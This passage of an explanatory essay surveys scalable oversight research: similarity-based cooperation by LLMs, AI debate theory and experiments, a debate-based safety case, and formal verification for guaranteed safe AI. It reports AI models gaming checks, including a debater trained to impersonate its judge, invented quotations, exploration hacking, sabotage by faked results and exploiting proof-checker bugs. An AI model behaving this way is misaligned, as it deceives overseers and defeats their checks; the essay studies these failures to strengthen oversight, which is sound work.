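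*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each model received a score, from 0 to 100 per cent, for how similar it was to the other player, but no code or written strategy. With no mention of similarity, eight of the models defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o chose more or less at random. With a score, six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, and cooperated less at higher scores.

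A language model classified the written reasoning as mostly aimed at maximising the player's own payoff. At high scores, up to 96 per cent of the reasoning also appealed to what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that similar reasoners will reach the same decision, so each should choose what would be best if both chose it. Many models treated the score as the probability q that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the bakery payoffs, closing is then worth 3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q and opening is worth 2, so closing is better if q is above one half. Unlike a FairBot, which needs a proof about the particular program it faces, a player reasoning this way needs only a correlation between the players.

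The difference matters when the evidence is bad. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how anyone will play. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated these scores as uninformative, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. Anyone able to fake a high score could exploit models that cooperate in response to one, whereas a FairBot would defect unless it found a proof.

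When the researchers calculated similarity scores from how often two models gave the same answers to moral dilemmas or a personality test, the models recovered about 72 per cent of the optimal welfare. On a very hard exam of expert knowledge, the models' answers differed so much that the scores were low and the models defected almost every time. When the models instead read each other's exam answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and cooperated far more often.

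## Debate between AI systems as a game with a provable outcome

Two FairBots can cooperate because each can prove what the other will do. A person supervising an AI system usually has no such proof and, as systems improve, may also become unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. This is a problem because developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. Scalable oversight is the task of supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, and rewarding the winner.

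### The game

The two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

Suppose the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge likes the sound of Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can say anything more to change the judge's mind. The judge didn't have to think of the passport, because Alice had a reason to look for the weak point in Bob's answer. Developers need the debates only for training, and can then use the system's answers directly.

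Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score when two professionals finish a game. That game is only one path through an enormous tree of possible moves, but if both players are strong, the result is evidence about the whole tree.

### What a judge with limited time can settle

The idea comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power but may lie. Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that such a verifier can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, although the time needed may grow exponentially.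 One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited.

Irving and colleagues showed that debate has the same reach. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 if Alice wins. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob replies with y, Alice can force a win if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", so a long debate has the form

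∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". It was already a standard result that every question in PSPACE has an equivalent formula of this kind. Alice, who argues for "yes", has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true. If both sides play perfectly, the winner therefore tells the judge the answer.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and they repeat the process with that half.

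| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge now only has to check whether 15 is prime, and it isn't, because 3 × 5 = 15. If Alice had said six and counted each half correctly, Bob would have had no false number to challenge. A direct count over all numbers of up to 100 binary digits would cover about 10³⁰ of them, but the debate would need only 100 halvings.

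Shamir's verifier needs only one prover, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that his theorem requires a task with an exact mathematical definition. In AI training the final authority is human judgement, which a protocol can consult but can't inspect. Shamir's result fails for computations that consult a black box of this kind, but a verifier can still check them efficiently if two provers compete.

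### From the theorem to real debates

Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only". To apply them to real AI systems, one has to make three bridging assumptions.

- The debaters play optimally, or nearly so. Training might never get there. Irving and colleagues imagined a cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then start lying again.
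- The judge is reliable. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a judge may have to check a step that involves unfamiliar concepts.
- In this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues called this their central claim and said that only experiments could show where it holds.

Problems with the last assumption appeared first. In *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), people acted as both the debaters and the judge, often debating physics questions. Barnes and Christiano blocked several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. For example, some debaters made a vague statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has gone since the statement.

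They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither debater can find. A dishonest debater makes one by repeatedly picking and arguing for subclaims that would support the false answer and that each have about an even chance of being true. Some subclaims will be false, but the debater doesn't know which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one. A sound argument can look the same to the judge, because it may also be long and a dishonest opponent can make the same objection to its steps.

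Suppose x is the product of two huge secret primes, like the number n in Rabin's encryption scheme. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten subclaims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor x, and nobody has published a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true subclaim and lose.

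In this case, refuting the lie is far harder than telling it. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can factor x. For realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their computing resources. This excludes much of what experts know, because experts often rely on experience and can't break their reasoning into steps that a layperson could check.

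### Changing the rules

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a debate in which Alice must write out her entire argument, Bob then names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If the argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs computing time of the order of T log T to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is.

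A second version allows for disagreement among human judges. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of judges would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges her prediction, judges examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side wins at least 60 per cent of such debates, and repeating the debate can raise that figure. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in those judgements can affect the final result.

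Both versions assume that a person with enough time could check the whole argument, and that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. The first assumption can be very demanding. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's reasoning may be short while the version that people can check is too long for the AI to write out. The debaters could explore only part of the long version by splitting it into subclaims, but that makes obfuscation possible again.

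*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that each is true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They split that subclaim in turn, and human judgement settles the last one. When Alice finds an error in Bob's probabilities and names its direction, she earns points in proportion to its size. The stakes rise each round.

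In the factoring example, suppose each of the ten ranges seems equally likely to contain the factor. Bob gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true, while still insisting that one is false. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's probability is only 10 percentage points too low. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error will be about 1 percentage point, so she gains very little from the lie.

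The theorem depends on how sensitive Alice's argument is to small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of error, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If an argument has ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results for arguments with d levels of splitting.

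- If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. He needs only moderately more computing power than she does. This holds even if her argument is unstable.

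Alice therefore does best by telling the truth, provided that a stable argument for it exists. But the guaranteed payoff can be tiny. With three levels of splitting, it is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Another theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than 95 per cent of questions correctly at equilibrium. With three levels and a ρ of 4, the theorem requires that she know the answers to the subclaims and have a stable argument on all but about 0.004 per cent of questions.

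The new rules stop obfuscated lies from winning, but they also reject true conclusions supported only by fragile arguments. Many of the honest physics arguments in Barnes and Christiano's debates were fragile, since one error among dozens of steps could invalidate the conclusion. The first version of the 2025 theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the researchers named on the current version found and corrected the mistake.

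### Tests with fixed debaters

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, received only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, and the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit at the start, accuracy was 74.4 per cent. The conditions were close to the theorem's, because the players searched thousands of continuations before each move and couldn't lie about a pixel.

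Studies of debate in ordinary language gave mixed results. Many compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, typically the right one half of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. In studies from 2022 to 2024, debate mostly helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed this advantage in 2024, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. The earlier gains may have come from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from the judge getting better at checking arguments.

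*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent. Language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the human judges, at 78.5 per cent compared with 70.1 per cent.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's score, which averages its performance on right and wrong solutions, by about 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other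 two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the theory, which assumes that the debaters know more than the judge.

In the 2018 theorem, longer debates let the judge settle harder questions, but when Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judge did no worse. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first response.

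In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments with 507 human participants, the researchers varied the rules and the number of judges. In the basic version, debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy did not improve it. Because there were only two answers to choose from, the judges ended up only modestly better than chance, whereas a perfect judge watching optimal play would always have been right.

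The results for language models were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9, though the drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had groups of models discuss their verdicts. In groups of similar models, a model in the minority switched to the majority's verdict more often when it was right than when it was wrong. More varied groups showed the reverse.

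### Training on debate

None of those experiments trained the debaters, although the theory is about where training leads. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In one setup, the model played Alice, who solved a problem and was rewarded if the judge thought her answer was right. In the other, it also played Bob, who criticised the solution and was rewarded when the judge rejected it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

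Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or Bob. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate, 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The difference in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

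Kenton and colleagues had to restrict Bob to get this result. In early runs he wrote longer and longer criticisms, which impressed the judge, and he soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the known correct answer, and he improved only slowly. He learned to recognise correct solutions well enough, so his difficulty was in convincing the judge. The theorems don't cover this difficulty because they assume that the judge checks the final step correctly.

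Extra rounds did help when the judge was weaker. When the researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, the judge stayed reliable for longer if Alice could answer Bob's criticism. This is closer to the theory than Elasky and colleagues' result, although Bob often bluffed and invented quotations, and Alice replied in capital letters.

### Debate as part of a safety case

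In a safety case, developers explain why a system won't cause serious harm where they plan to use it, and back each step of the argument with evidence. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre, which its operators reset after each job. The case depends on four claims:

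1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. It will stay that accurate in use, because training on debates continues.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, which was not yet published. A proof would contribute to the first two claims. It would show that well-matched players can reach equilibrium with realistic computing power, and that the debate gives roughly the same answers as an exhaustive one in which human judges examine every possible argument. The rest of the case needs other evidence, much of it from training:

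- Training has settled down. Developers can check whether further training still brings improvements.
- It has settled on the best strategies. A model might avoid trying a successful strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues knew of no robust way to rule this out.
- The judges make few systematic errors, and the AI models that stand in for them during training imitate them accurately.
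- Most of the relevant questions have stable arguments. In their diagram of the case, Buhl and colleagues left the box for this evidence empty.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low as the work changes.

The fourth claim depends on the setting. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per job and 1 per cent of them are bad. The developers would have to show that sabotage takes many more than ten bad actions, even if the agent times them to do the most damage. The argument fails where a single error could be disastrous, and Buhl and colleagues judged it "not strong with current techniques" even for their limited setting.

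Kenton and colleagues' experiment provides some of the missing evidence. Alice and Bob seemed to stop improving about 40 per cent of the way through training, which suggests that training can stabilise. But the judge made a systematic error in being persuaded by Bob's long-winded criticism, and the experiment didn't test for exploration hacking.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this line of work for using the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. Engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly tried to justify a finished system. The criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues, who designed the training method and the isolated data centre as parts of the case.

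## Formal verification and the proposal for AI with proven safety guarantees

Buhl and colleagues could offer evidence, but not proof, of how a trained agent would behave. Engineers can use formal verification to prove how some ordinary software will behave. In 2024, researchers including Omohundro and Russell proposed that advanced AI systems should come with guarantees of this kind.

### Proving that a small program is correct

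A farm packs its eggs in boxes of six. Given n eggs, a short program works out how many boxes the farm can fill and how many eggs are left over.

1. Set *boxes* to 0 and *left* to n.
2. As long as *left* is 6 or more, take 6 from *left*, add 1 to *boxes*, and repeat.

The specification requires that, for any whole number of eggs n ≥ 0, the program stops with n = 6 × boxes + left, where left is between 0 and 5. For 20 eggs, it stops with 3 boxes and 2 eggs left over.

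A proof covers every n by using an invariant, a statement that stays true however many times the program repeats step 2. Here the invariant is that n = 6 × boxes + left and that left is at least 0.

- It is true at the start, because n = 6 × 0 + n.
- Step 2 keeps it true. The extra box adds 6 to the sum and the smaller value of left removes 6. Left was at least 6, so it can't become negative.
- The program stops, because left shrinks every time and can't go below 0.
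- When it stops, left is below 6. Together with the invariant, that is the specification.

In Dafny, a programming language built for verification, the programmer writes the program, its specification and any necessary invariants, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest of the proof. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that writing hints such as invariants takes knowledge of logic that most software developers don't have. For harder proofs, people use proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), and spell out the argument in much more detail. A fairly small program called a checker then tests each step against the rules of logic and rejects a bad proof regardless of who wrote it.

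### What has to be right for the proof to matter

The farm could still order the wrong number of boxes if somebody miscounts the eggs, or if there is a bug in the chip or in the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip. The specification may also be too weak, like the one a lift could meet by never moving. Engineers call the things a proof takes for granted its trusted base.

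The standard example of large-scale verification is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls other programs' access to memory and devices). In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4's C code does what its specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

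That first proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code were correct. Researchers later extended it to the compiled machine code, so it no longer relied on the compiler being correct. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attack by hired testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

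### A world model, a specification and a verifier

An operating system's job is to manage a computer, and a mathematician can describe a computer quite exactly. An AI system that drives cars or designs medicines affects people and cells as well. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore proposed adding a description of the world. Their "guaranteed safe" system has three parts besides the AI:

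- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

The AI can remain a black box. For example, it might submit each plan to the verifier, which would block any plan it could not show to be safe. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. It should, where possible, err towards including too many outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues would like the public to decide together how much risk the specification allows.

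Their case for this starts with the weakness of testing. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safety precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers also rely on generous safety margins and inspections.

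For each part of the proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues rank different versions by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect, audited by experts | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Judges' intuitions about what is safe | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | A complete account of everything people might want |
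| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read |

Only the top three of the verifier's eleven levels count as strong guarantees. The lowest of these three is a search that measures how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined.

### A water tank

A simple example shows the difference between what engineers can prove and what they must assume. Suppose a water tank can hold 100 litres and must never overflow. Once a minute, a controller reads the water level. If the reading is 85 litres or less, the controller opens the inlet valve for the next minute. Otherwise it keeps the valve shut.

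The world model assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 2 litres, an open valve lets in at most 10 litres a minute, and a shut valve lets in nothing. The invariant is that the level never exceeds 97 litres. If the controller opens the valve, the true level is at most 85 + 2 = 87 litres, so a minute later it is at most 97. If the controller keeps the valve shut, the level can't rise. As long as the tank starts at or below 97 litres, it never overflows.

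Now suppose the owner trains a neural network to fill the tank when electricity is cheap, and nobody understands how it makes its decisions. If the network controls the valve only at readings of 85 or less, and a simple rule shuts the valve above that, the same proof still works. The engineer can therefore verify the system without verifying the network, which is the most attractive feature of the proposal. This works here because shutting the valve is always safe. If the tank must never run dry either, the engineer also needs a limit on how much water people draw, and a burst pipe could exceed that limit.

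Nobody could find the invariant for a power grid by hand. Ammann describes research on neural certificates, in which a network learns a function that serves the same purpose as the 97-litre line. One kind, called a barrier function, is negative in every state where the plant may start and positive in every dangerous state, and the plant can't move from a state where the function is negative to one where it is positive. Finding such a function may take a lot of computing, but checking it takes far less.

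The proof is correct, but it does not cover a float that sticks at 60 litres. The controller would then keep the valve open and the tank would overflow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model is safe in the world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

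The tank's controller takes 525,600 steps a year. The formula guarantees only a 59 per cent chance of a year without an overflow if ε is one in a million, and a 99.95 per cent chance if ε is one in a billion. But to be 95 per cent confident from observation alone that ε is below one in a billion, the owner would need about three billion minutes without a failure, which is about 5,700 years for one tank. An engineer would instead fit an overflow pipe and study how floats fail.

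### The claim that proof is the only path

A year earlier, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had made the stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Under its plan, chips would run only programs that came with a proof that they met the required specifications. George Necula had developed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s for much simpler properties. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would also require proofs. A terrorist group would then be unable to design, make or spread an engineered virus.

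Tegmark and Omohundro reason that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". That is true of the formal model, but real hardware can behave in ways the model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, acknowledge that attackers have already hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In one such attack, called Rowhammer, a program reads the same row of memory cells so often that bits flip in the rows beside it. This attack is impossible in the usual model of a computer, where a memory cell keeps its value until a program writes to it.

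Their proposed remedy is to extend the proofs down to the physics of the chips and to add sensors that detect tampering. Ben Goertzel, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objects that such a proof could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. This seems a lesser worry than the difficulty of the proofs themselves. As Dalrymple and colleagues reply, present physics is accurate in the conditions where computers operate, and Rowhammer relies on an ordinary electrical disturbance. The designers' model was too simple to include that disturbance, and a more detailed model would be much harder to prove anything about.

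The claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI also needs an argument. Tegmark and Omohundro say that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit the weaknesses. Like MIRI's 2013 slogan, this is a forecast, not a theorem. Even if proof were the only way to get a guarantee, other methods might still keep a system under control.

Tegmark and Omohundro concede that large neural networks are too messy to verify easily. They expect networks to discover useful algorithms, which other tools would then extract and rewrite as ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a program that did this for a network trained to add numbers. The program produced Python code, and a proof in Dafny showed that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen. Tegmark calls this a toy example. People already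 knew a short program for addition, and it is unclear whether a language model's ability to hold a conversation could ever be rewritten as code simple enough for a person or a verifier to check.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that engineers lack the world models such proofs would need. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with those rules, a verifier would need better data about the present state of the world than anyone can collect. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

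In DNA synthesis, the difficulty of verification depends heavily on the specification. Verifying that a machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens is not very hard, since the verifier only has to compare strings of letters. But Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that rejects any sequence that could contribute to something harmful, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease. Biologists don't yet know what all of human DNA does, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proposal of this kind requires something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

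Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety assumes something about the world. Theirs at least states its assumptions openly, so a regulator can challenge them. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The point about openness is good. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because a burglar can plan a successful robbery without being able to list everything that might happen in the house, and a verifier needs something closer to that list.

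People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest specifying a set of things people might do and proving safety for all of them. This works for the tank, where the amount people draw is between zero and a known maximum. It would work badly for a chatbot, because a user who might do anything could use almost any advice to cause harm, and the verifier would have to block nearly every answer.

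Harm is difficult to define. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. The designers could forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. They could also forbid something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a system that searches hard for permitted actions may find harmful ones that the measure misses.

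Even a specification that is easy to write can fail to capture what people want from it. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is simple to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also note that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A lock that opened only for that code would have met the specification.

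Large networks are also hard to prove things about because of their size. In a common design, each artificial neuron is either on or off for a given input, and each pattern of on and off neurons gives the network a different formula. Three hundred neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, and language models have millions of neurons. Verification tools can rule out most patterns without examining them one by one. This lets them prove some properties of small networks, such as that slightly changing the brightness of a picture won't change the label the network gives it. These proofs cover only the network's inputs and outputs, so proving anything about outcomes would also require a world model.

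Defenders therefore tend to limit the proposal to narrower systems, which is sensible. Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup controller that brings the system to a safe state. They note that switching the AI off may not be enough, since a moving car still needs a driver. They would also approve a system for a limited period only, so the verifier has less to prove. Chip designers already divide the work in a similar way, proving that small parts such as a division circuit are correct and testing the whole chip with random inputs.

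### Whether a formal safety argument is a better one

Whichever system they choose, developers still have to connect the proof to the evidence about floats, valves and people. Safety engineers were debating how to do this long before the AI proposals. In *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010), John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, suggested writing parts of a safety case in formal logic so that a computer could check the reasoning. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013), he separated doubts about the reasoning from doubts about what the engineers know. Software can deal with the first kind, but Rushby thought the second kind was the main challenge and needed human experience.

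In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Patrick Graydon of NASA surveyed proposals to formalise safety arguments. He found it unclear whether formalising an argument improves it, or improves it enough to justify the cost. He also feared that fewer people would be able to read the result, and called for experiments to settle the matter.

The tank example supports both positions. Suppose the safety case argues that the sensor is calibrated, that calibrated sensors are accurate to within 2 litres, and therefore that this sensor is too. The technician may have calibrated it only at 20°C, while the second premise is true only of sensors calibrated across the whole temperature range. A checker would still accept the argument, because the formal version uses the same symbol for both meanings of "calibrated". A sensor specialist might notice the mistake in plain English but might never read the formal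 version. But in a case with thousands of steps, having a machine check the logic gives the specialist more time to check the premises.

### Proofs written by machines

For most of this debate, the labor that proofs required was itself an objection, because few projects could devote 20 person-years to verifying 8,700 lines of code. That has changed quickly. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the verification company Galois was surprised to find that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps alone, though it still needed an expert to manage the project. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification mainstream. He argued that proofs are an ideal job for language models because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes, and the model can try again.

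Less than a year later, Anthropic and the company Theorem had machine-written proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes. The AI model Claude wrote the theorems from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each theorem states that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

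The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. It also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib conforms to the published standard. Conformance is a much stronger property than not crashing, since a library for opening photographs could show the wrong picture every time without crashing.

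In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a result of the second, stronger kind. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote over three million lines of proof in Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messages, not all of Signal's code library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

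Both projects proved facts about compiled programs, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. Keles approves of this in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), but warns that the base is still huge. In Anthropic's case it includes models of the RISC-V chip and of how Linux runs a program, the definitions in the theorems, and the proof checker. An AI system that searches hard enough for a proof might find one that exploits a bug in the checker, and Lean users now run an additional tool to guard against this.

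Keles also thinks that the phrase "formally verified" has become less informative now that proofs are easy to produce. When verification took years, researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, and others reviewed the result and built on it. Now that a machine can verify thousands of trivial properties, he wants people to name the properties they have proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, argue similarly in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

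### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to carry out the proposal, the Safeguarded AI programme, has moved in the same direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched it in 2024 with Dalrymple as director and a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

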